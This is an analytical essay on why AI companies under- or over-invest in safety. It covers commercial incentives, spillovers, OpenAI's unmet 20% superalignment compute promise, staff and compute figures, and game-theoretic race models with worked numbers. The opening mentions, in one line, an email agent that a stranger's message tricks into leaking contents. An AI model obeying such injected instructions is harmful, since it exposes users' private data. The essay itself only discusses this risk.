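Some safety work is part of making a good product, so companies have commercial reasons to do it. Customers want a model that follows instructions, doesn't invent facts, and resists some kinds of misuse. For example, a business won't give an agent access to its email if a stranger can send a message that tricks the agent into leaking the contents.

Trout uses hallucinations, in which an AI invents facts, as an example of how competition can help with safety. Chatbots have made up company policies when talking to customers, and such errors discourage banks and other cautious buyers from using AI for important work. A company that solved the problem would gain a large advantage over its rivals, so Trout expects companies to invest heavily in solving it. He expects them to invest much less in preventing rare catastrophes, because customers can't see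 that one product is slightly less likely than another to cause a disaster.

| Safety work | Who benefits most | Commercial reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing invented facts | Customers | Strong |
| Following instructions reliably | Customers | Strong |
| Stopping strangers from hijacking an agent | Customers, and people whose data it holds | Strong |
| Refusing to help build a biological weapon | Outsiders | Weaker: mainly avoiding blame and lawsuits |
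| Learning to control AI much more capable than today's | Everyone, including rivals, at some later date | Weakest |

The division between safety and product work can change, because a method that a company develops to control future systems may also make current ones more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's preferences. Trout counts it as safety research, but it is also central to how companies make chatbots that people want to use. Companies have refined it extensively, as one would expect when safety work is also profitable.

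Another problem with exploratory safety research is that other companies can use its results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new method would cost $100 million to develop and would be worth $40 million to each of four companies. Together they would gain $160 million, but no single company would pay for it if the other three could copy the method once it was published. Economists call the benefits to the other companies spillovers, and Trout suspects that they leave this kind of research underfunded.

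Trout cites a survey of machine learning researchers as evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. Seventy percent said that society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it does. When the question also listed biased decisions as an example of what safety research covers, the 70% total stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. This is a reasonable guess, but respondents may have considered bias less important, however much companies already spent on it. The survey also measured researchers' opinions rather than company spending.

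Companies pay for some work that mainly protects outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Few customers would have paid extra for those safeguards. The companies may have feared blame or new laws, or their staff may have cared about the potential victims, but we can't tell which from the spending alone.

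### Safety when one company builds on another's model

Many businesses pay for access to another company's AI model and build a product on top of it. The business and the model provider can both work on safety, and each may hope that the other will. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this situation using a game between one model provider and several competing firms that use its model. The example is travel agencies whose customer service chatbots might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

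The game has four stages:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over a fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms compete for customers.

When a chatbot makes a mistake, the firm that deployed it, not the provider, bears the cost. The provider still has some reason to care about safety, because it can charge more for a safer model.

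Safety training consists of collecting examples and training on them. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*a* + *b* / *N*^β,

where *N* is the effective number of safety examples behind its product, *b* reflects how costly mistakes are, and β is how quickly training reduces them. If each example costs λ, and the provider hasn't already done enough, the firm will add training until

*N* = (β*bA* / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

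Here *A* is how much profit the firm gains when its unit cost falls slightly. This gain is large when rivals sell similar products, since a firm with lower costs can take their customers. But sales that one firm takes from another add nothing to the industry's total profit. Tsoy therefore finds that competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise that total.

When five firms sell moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), each firm's own gain from lower costs is about 2.3 times the figure that would maximise industry profit. If β is 1, the firms do about 53% more safety training than they would choose collectively. This may still be too little for the public, because Tsoy's measure of industry profit leaves out consumers, and even the broader measure of market welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

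The provider, by contrast, may do too little safety training. Its training helps every firm that uses the model, but it has to bargain for payment and keeps only part of the value. Suppose it charges a flat subscription, has the same bargaining power as each firm, and needs four times as many examples to double the effect of its training. If the firms also do some safety training themselves, Tsoy's formulas imply that the provider does only about a quarter as much as would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would pay it to do more if they could agree on how to divide the cost.

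In this model, competition from additional firms can reduce total safety training if the provider leaves most of that work to the firms. Each firm earns less when there are more of them, so it gains less from a safer product. But a provider with enough customers may do so much safety training itself that none of the firms needs to add any.

Frontier companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are providers in this sense, but they also sell chatbots directly to the public. They probably have more reason to care about everyday mistakes than Tsoy's provider does, because people can easily connect ChatGPT's bad behavior to OpenAI. The main version of the model also has only one provider, so it can't show what happens when several race each other. And Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks, since the cost formula assumes small, frequent mistakes that become rarer with more training data. The result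 is therefore not evidence that competition will prevent disasters.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the most specific public promise about safety resources in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). The company announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (computing power, mostly in the form of specialised chips) to the effort over that period.

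OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received close to the promised amount. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him it got a much smaller share in OpenAI's regular budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between reviews, executives routinely refused. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

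Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name. After resigning, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

The promise was also vague enough that OpenAI and its critics could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had kept it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or very little for three years and then a large amount in the fourth. OpenAI's announcement also said it expected many teams to contribute, so some of the computing power could have gone to people outside the superalignment team.

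The words "to date" mattered even more, because the promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and AI companies' computing power was growing fast. Suppose OpenAI's total doubled every year, from 100 units to 200, 400 and 800. On the most generous reading, the team would have received 20 units a year, or about 5% of the total over the four years. On the reading of 5% a year, it would have received 5 units a year, or little more than 1%. Any rapid growth gives a similar result.

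The multitask model fits this case well. OpenAI had created a separate team for work that was hard to measure, but the team had to compete for chips every three months against projects with visible results. That process would have favoured those projects even if every executive wanted the research to succeed.

Office politics is another explanation. Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023, and never returned to work after the company reinstated Altman. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after this, and sources also told him that Sutskever had been the team's only member with enough influence to win it computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the dispute could have made it worse but didn't start it. A forecaster who knew only OpenAI's commercial incentives could have predicted pressure on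 the team's budget, but not that its leader would lose a fight over control of the company.

The team's end can also be read more favourably. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organisation. This could help if it brought them closer to the people who build the models. But it also put the hard-to-measure work back beside the easily measured work, the arrangement Holmström and Milgrom warned about. Holmes agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

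Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike by describing an approach based on rigorous testing and close feedback. Kahn read this as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on making future models safe. Testing current models is valuable, and of all safety work it has the most obvious benefits for the next product.

### Staff, papers and disclosures

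Counts of safety staff are easier to find than budgets, but they are hard to interpret. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* reported in August 2024 that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) had left. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later testified that she left at the end of 2024 after the company had disbanded two of its safety teams. Both accounts suggest that long-term safety work at OpenAI fell sharply that year.

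Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in 2026 that about 200 people at the company work on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, a live report from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He listed teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness for dangerous capabilities, alignment, rules for model behaviour, and investigations. He also said that other teams had taken over some of the research of disbanded teams.

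These accounts could both be true. A company can lose half of the people who study the control of future systems and still employ many more to work on the safety of current products. A company that responded to commercial incentives in the way described above would do this. But Kolter's figure doesn't show how many of the 200 do each kind of work, and OpenAI might well have hired replacements after 2024. A useful count would be annual and would separate the two kinds of work.

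Published papers give a little more detail about what kind of research companies do. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams reviewed papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 relevant to safe AI development and sorted them by approach. They found few or no papers on three approaches: deliberately creating misaligned models to study them, the safety of many AI systems interacting, and designs that are safe from the start. They doubted that companies would gain much more incentive to work on these approaches.

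This is roughly what one would expect if companies favoured safety work that helps their products, but papers are a poor measure of effort. Companies keep some safety research private, sometimes to avoid helping people bypass their safeguards. A small team can also publish more than a large one that spends its time testing models before release.

Companies disclosed more about their safety practices in 2025 and 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. In these frameworks, a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks describe procedures, which a company can follow with a large or very small budget.

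In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development driven by AI had used about 12%. The estimate covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety work. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

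Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are shares of different things, so they can't be compared directly. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by a certain date to one research problem. Anthropic reported the share of its current research computing that went to safety work of every kind. If research took half of Anthropic's computing power and customers used the rest, the same safety work would be 3% of the total.

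The figure also changed as others repeated it, within days of Anthropic publishing a clear estimate. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that the company devotes between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to "safety monitoring". This range seems to combine the share for safety with the separate share for AI-driven research. The report also omits that the estimate covered only research computing, and it describes safety work in general as monitoring.

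Many other percentages are worse because nobody can trace them to an estimate. Articles and talks often claim that AI companies spend some small percentage of their budgets on safety, without naming a company, year or method. Readers should be able to find out who measured the figure, what they counted as safety, and what total they divided by. Without these details, the figure may be a guess that many people have copied, and repetition isn't evidence that it's correct.

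Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show whether a company spends enough. In the model of care, the right amount depends on how large the possible damage is and how much each dollar reduces the risk, not on the company's total budget. The efficient $461 million would be 46% of a $1 billion budget but less than 5% of a $10 billion one.

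## How racing shifts effort from safety to speed

The model of care left out competitors. In a race, where arriving earlier than rivals brings a larger reward, safety effort costs a company money and also lowers its chance of winning. A company may then cut its safety effort even if an accident would ruin it along with everyone else. Economists and AI researchers have built several models of this trade-off, and the models reach different conclusions about when it does the most damage.

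### A small race

The race below is invented and simple enough to solve by hand. Each of *n* firms puts a share *x* of its effort into speed and the rest, 1 − *x*, into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its own speed divided by the total speed of all the firms. If it wins, it avoids disaster with probability 1 − *x*. A safe win is worth 1 to the firm, while a disaster or a rival's win is worth nothing.

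If *S* is the combined speed of the rivals, the firm's expected payoff is

*x*(1 − *x*) / (*x* + *S*).

The firm should add speed until a little more no longer raises this payoff. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(1 − 2*x*)(*x* + *S*) = *x*(1 − *x*).

The firms are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same *x*. Then *S* = (*n* − 1)*x*, and the condition reduces to *n*(1 − 2*x*) = 1 − *x*, which gives

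*x* = (*n* − 1) / (2*n* − 1).

Two firms each put a third of their effort into speed, so the winner avoids disaster 67% of the time. The figure is 60% with three firms and 56% with five, and it never falls below 50%, however many firms join.

Suppose two firms each start by putting only 5% of their effort into speed. Each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.475. If one firm raises that share to 18%, the best reply to its rival's 5%, its expected payoff rises to 0.64 and its rival's falls to 0.21. The rival's best reply is then 28%, the first firm goes to 32%, and they eventually settle at 33% each. Each firm again has an even chance of winning, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.475 to 0.33.

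The outcome improves if losing is less bad for a firm. Suppose each firm values a rival's safe win half as much as its own. With two firms, the condition becomes 2(1 − 2*x*) = 1.5(1 − *x*), so *x* is 20% and safety is 80%.

| Number of firms | Safety if a rival's win is worth nothing | Safety if it is worth half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 56% | 71% |

In this example, making defeat less bad for the loser increases safety by 13 percentage points when there are two firms. Reducing the number of firms from five to two under the original payoffs increases it by 11 points.

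### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI between teams that differ in ability, as real competitors do. Several later models build on it. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

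Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A team can gain at most one point by abandoning safety, so *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 10, most leads in ability are too big for a rival to overcome by abandoning safety. If *μ* is 0.5, a weak team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions. In every version of the model, a higher *μ* makes disaster less likely.

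The logic is easiest to follow when all the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and winning would then be worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The runner-up gives up the chase if the second figure is at least as large, so the leader can choose any safety level up to

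*s* = Δ / *e*,

with a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 30% safety. If the enmity is 0.5, it chooses 60%. The size of the lead matters more here than the leader's own attitude to risk, and a capable team with a close rival is dangerous.

Besides hatred, enmity covers how much more a company earns by winning than by losing, and a contract can change that difference. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that all the firms value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half and the leader's safety doubles, up to the maximum. If the firms regard the donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity falls by only about 38%. Firms would still have to trust the winner to pay, and by then the winner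 might be powerful enough to refuse.

Adding teams usually makes the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model more dangerous, but it can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. At an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 56% to 72% if *μ* is 1, but lowers it from about 2% to 0.5% if *μ* is 6. Only weak teams take risks with safety in that version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

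### Whether to reveal who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues' most surprising result concerns information. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams, *μ* and enmity | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
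| 2 teams, *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In all three rows, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a team that learns it has a close rival has a reason to cut corners. If teams already know their own capability, whether it is safer for them to know each other's too seems to depend on enmity. Knowing everyone's capability is the most dangerous condition in the top row, where enmity is high, but not in the second.

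The model also assumes that the highest score wins for certain, which is rarely true of research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this for a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)).

In this formula, *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives the stronger state a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and a 65% chance if *m* is 6. In Armstrong and colleagues' version, *m* is infinite, so any lead guarantees a win.

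Allowing for luck changes the advice. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge, except in highly decisive races. When capabilities are public, states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are close and drop their precautions. The calming effect is stronger when a small lead doesn't settle much, because cutting corners then gains little. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with *μ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the ranking switches at *m* = 6. Even above that point the difference may be slight, since Armstrong and colleagues' formulas put the risk at about 49.5% under both conditions as *m* grows without limit.

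Nobody has measured *m* for AI, so a regulator can't look up its value to decide whether companies should disclose their progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. If they are right, a race to scale up a known method is more dangerous than a race to find a new one.

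Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the private case with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles as fast as it could in response. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviet Union had 4. A state that thinks it is losing takes risks, even if it is mistaken. The example fits the model well, but they picked it to illustrate a prediction, so it doesn't test that prediction.

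They also ask what happens if the loser can cause a disaster too, for instance by running unsafe tests. Each side then gets less benefit from its own caution, because part of the danger comes from its rival. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' safety affects the outcome equally, their formula implies that each side chooses only 55% as much safety as when only the winner's safety matters (unless both were already at the maximum). The case where either side can cause a disaster seems closer to the position of AI companies, which run powerful models internally long before anyone could declare a winner.

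### Racing at a loss

In some models, companies keep racing even when the chance of disaster gives winning a negative expected value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, the firms still race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the one that gets there.

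An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI. A safe win is worth 100 to the winner, a disaster is worth −100 to each firm, and the chance of disaster is 60% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 40 − 60 = −20 on average. A firm that drops out still suffers if its rival causes a disaster, so its expected payoff is −60. If it stays in, with an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 20 − 60 = −40. Staying in is better than dropping out, although both firms would prefer that nobody built AGI. An article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita work, reports the same argument from Dziuda and applies it to executives who warn about AI while building it.

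A worse disaster doesn't necessarily deter firms from racing. If each firm loses 1,000 in a disaster, quitting is worth −600 and racing −580, so racing is still better by 20. The loss from disaster lowers both values by the same amount, so it cancels out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) derives a similar cancellation for two players deciding when to deploy AGI, and calls the conditions under which they deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". This region grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because the expected loss increases while the incentive to go first stays the same.

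The cancellation holds only if the firm's decision doesn't affect the risk. Suppose that staying in the race makes its rival hurry, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 62%. If a disaster means a loss of 100, racing is worth −43 and quitting −60, so the firm should still race. If the loss is 1,000, racing is worth −601 and quitting −600, so the firm should quit. The size of the disaster therefore matters again even when the firm's effect on the risk is small. Gan, whose own model is discussed below, reports that high risk does rule out perpetual racing in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh.

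Executives who think like this have a selfish reason to support rules that bind everyone, so a company can sincerely call for regulation without being altruistic. They may also gain by publicly committing to go more slowly. UChicago Harris reports that if one firm in the model can make that promise convincingly, its competitors should slow down too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm can do more safety work alongside its capability work. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry, so a regulator would need to know whether the industry was above or below the threshold. The model shows that a threshold exists, but not whether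 today's industry is above it.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

A firm that goes first lets everyone else learn from its mistakes, a drawback these models leave out. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each choose between releasing a product immediately and testing it privately for one period. The product may be unsafe and cause great harm, and the firm bears only part of that harm. An early release reveals whether the product is safe, and the firm can withdraw it if it isn't. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, but a firm that waits can see whether its rival's product is safe.

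Compared with what would maximise their joint profit, both firms may release too early, in a race to the bottom, or too few may release early, because each hopes the other will run the experiment. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the outcome moves from a race to the bottom to too little early release. At still higher risks, neither firm releases early, and competition makes no difference.

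In Choi and colleagues' model, the race to the bottom happens when the risk is fairly low. This is nearly the reverse of Tan's result, mainly because a firm in Choi and colleagues' model can withdraw a faulty product. Their model suits failures that people notice and can undo, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, while Tan's suits a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

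A race to the bottom is also more likely when the two firms' technologies are similar. Going first benefits a firm only if its rival later has a safe product to compete with, which is more likely when the two products share strengths and flaws. This is worrying because AI companies use much the same methods.

Sometimes whether two firms release early depends only on what each expects the other to do. If private testing reveals more than watching a rival would, one firm's early release makes the other more eager to release early too. Both waiting can then be an equilibrium, and so can both rushing, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by "fear of missing out". The same incentives could lead to either outcome, so knowing them wouldn't be enough to predict which.

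Choi and colleagues also find that a company can wait too long if it pays for all the harm, because it doesn't capture all the benefits of its product. This qualifies the model of care, in which paying for all the harm leads a company to the socially best choice. For a monopolist, private and social incentives line up when the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of customers' gain to the company's profit. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a third of the harm. With two firms, each is still tempted to go first when liability is set this way.

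### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much faster a race would go, which none of these models does. The estimate covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

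The hazard measures danger as the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur, given that it hasn't happened yet. It rises with capability and falls as safety researchers learn more. Delay therefore gives researchers time to learn more before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also exposes the world to each earlier system for longer.

Racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, extend the time to finish to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

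Gan attributes the difference to two forces. One is the contest for a commercial prize, which rewards a company for arriving before its rivals. The other he calls the hazard externality: a catastrophe would wipe out all three companies' stakes, but each counts only the loss of its own. Together they determine how much a month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a company will accept it. Under the common rule, the threshold is the monthly discount rate *r*, or 0.25%. For a racing company it is

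*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of companies, *κ* is how strongly the contest rewards an early arrival, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With *N* = 3, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the threshold comes to 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. That is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

To compare the two forces, Gan removes one at a time.

| Forces at work | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
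|---|---|---|
| Both (racing) | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest from the full race lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the hazard externality has already been removed, removing the contest lowers the risk only from 33% to 6%, or 39% of the gap. The contest accounts for 65% when averaged over the two orders, but there is no single correct way to divide the gap between the two forces, because each increases the other's effect.

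This split also comes from assumptions rather than measurements of the AI industry. Gan assumed that companies race at 50%, taking the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Discounting and the hazard externality could explain a threshold of only 0.75%, so he set the strength of the contest to supply the missing 7.5%. If companies race because their executives are overconfident, or because they think the danger is small, this method would still attribute the racing to the contest.

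The results are sensitive to these inputs. In Gan's own checks, halving the strength of the contest lowers the risk under racing from 75% to 49%, and doubling it raises the risk to 81%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so the hazard externality becomes the larger part. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes companies choose the assumed speed.

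The 69-month figure also looks fragile. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the companies do, which would multiply it almost 3,000-fold over that period. By the end, 0.06% of a company's computing power would be more than all it had at the start. It is hard to see who would pay for such growth at companies doing almost no capability research. A more plausible comparison lets the common rule delay arrival by at most 12 months. The best result is then a 30-month period with a 47% chance of catastrophe.

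The direction of the results is more persuasive than their size. If only one company drops to the coordinated research share, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same restraint would achieve if it bound all three. The result fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' claim that rivals respond to a credible commitment, but suggests the response may be modest.

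In Gan's model, publishing every capability finding in full and immediately would work much better, because no company could get ahead of the others and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, by contrast, teams learn from public information who is ahead but not how to catch up. Gan's model leaves out foreign rivals, who would also get the findings.

He applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed, but that it could reduce the danger by increasing safety work. If every company raised its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power and put all the rest into capability research, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%.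 With a common rule on speed, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4%. But the model leaves out auditors. If an auditor's bad report persuaded a board to postpone a launch, the company would slow down even without a rule on speed.

### The assumptions behind these results

Most of these models assume that speed and safety compete for the same resources. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, a team gives up one point of performance for each point of safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model divides a fixed budget between the two, and Gan's divides a fixed supply of chips. In Choi and colleagues' model, the resource is time, since a firm can't test its product privately for another period and also release it first.

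In the small race, suppose an hour of safety work also adds a quarter as much to a firm's speed as an hour spent on speed alone, perhaps because a more reliable model makes the firm's own engineers more productive. Each firm then puts 89% of its effort into safety instead of 67% when there are two firms, and 74% instead of 56% when there are five. If the fraction is a third, two firms put all their effort into safety, so racing causes no harm, even though the prize still goes to one winner and each firm is as selfish as before.

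Some safety work helps in this way, as the uses of human feedback suggest, but some doesn't. A safeguard against biological weapons doesn't make engineers faster, and a company that waits a month for test results loses that month. The models are therefore most convincing about this second kind of work. A forecaster who applied them to a company's whole safety budget would probably underestimate how much of it would survive.

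They also assume that the companies know the odds, but real executives don't. An executive who sees no danger would rush even without a rival, so reducing competition wouldn't make that company any safer.

Finally, most of the models treat the race as a single choice. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams set their safety level once, and in Gan's, companies keep the same research share throughout. Companies that interact repeatedly could reward each other's restraint or punish a rival that broke a promise. Researchers also dispute whether the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If they don't, companies might show restraint even in a single interaction.

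## Why the same payoffs can lead to racing or to restraint

Whether two companies race or hold back can depend on a single payoff, the one a company gets by racing after its rival has stopped. Suppose that two companies each choose either to stop developing more powerful AI or to keep racing, with invented payoffs. If both stop, each gets 4, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one stops, it gets 0 and the company that keeps racing gets 5.

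| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't help, because a company certain that its rival will stop still does better by racing.

Now suppose that racing alone pays only 3, perhaps because the company that wins would also suffer from any accident.

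| | Rival stops | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Each company should now do whatever the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both companies stop and one in which both race. If *q* is the chance that the rival stops, the expected payoff is 4*q* from stopping and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. Stopping is therefore at least as good as racing when *q* is 50% or more.

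The game changes type when *T*, the payoff from racing alone, reaches 4. Below 4 it is a stag hunt, and a company will stop only if it thinks the chance that its rival will stop is at least 1 / (5 − *T*). That threshold is 33% when *T* is 2 and 91% when *T* is 3.9. A stag hunt can therefore still end in a race, and probably will when *T* is close to 4.

### Is AI a prisoner's dilemma?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, doubts that AI development is the prisoner's dilemma people usually have in mind when they call it an arms race. In her version of an ordinary arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side with more weapons takes the other side's 10 units. A side that builds alone therefore gains 9, and building is the better choice whatever the other side does. For AI, she adds a chance that building destroys everything both sides have. If that chance is 50%, a side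 loses an average of 1 unit if it builds alone, 6 if both build, and 10 if only the other side builds. Each side then does better to build if the other builds and to hold back if the other holds back.

With Grace's payoffs, which she stresses are made up, the game is a prisoner's dilemma as long as the chance of destruction is below 45%. Between 45% and 90% it is a stag hunt, and above 90% neither side should build even if the other does. Restraint in a stag hunt can require a lot of trust. At a 50% chance of destruction, a side should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will too.

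The boundary depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good it would be to win. Suppose that both sides get 0 if they stop, a safe win is worth *W*, a disaster costs *D*, and the chance of disaster is *p*. Racing alone then pays (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is less than 0 when

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*).

If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. People who think extinction is possible and far worse than losing a market should therefore rarely see a prisoner's dilemma.

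The harm a side would suffer from a rival's win isn't in this formula, but it affects how sure that side must be that the rival will stop before it should stop too. Suppose that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, that its chance is 20% whether one side races or both do, and that each side is equally likely to win if both race. If a rival's win is as bad for a side as its own win is good, it should stop if it is at least 44% sure that the rival will. If a rival's win is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. Fear of a rival's win therefore makes racing more likely, though it doesn't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

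In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) argues that companies can be racing even if the incentives don't reward it, contrary to a common inference. She compares them to champions playing chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. The players are really playing chess, but they have chosen a bad strategy. She suggests picturing rival cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates without anyone knowing whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, where a city gains nothing from being first if its horse is full of soldiers.

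Her distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss agreements as hopeless. Both arguments hold only if racing is in the racers' interest. But a forecaster needs to know what the racers believe about their interests, even if those beliefs are wrong.

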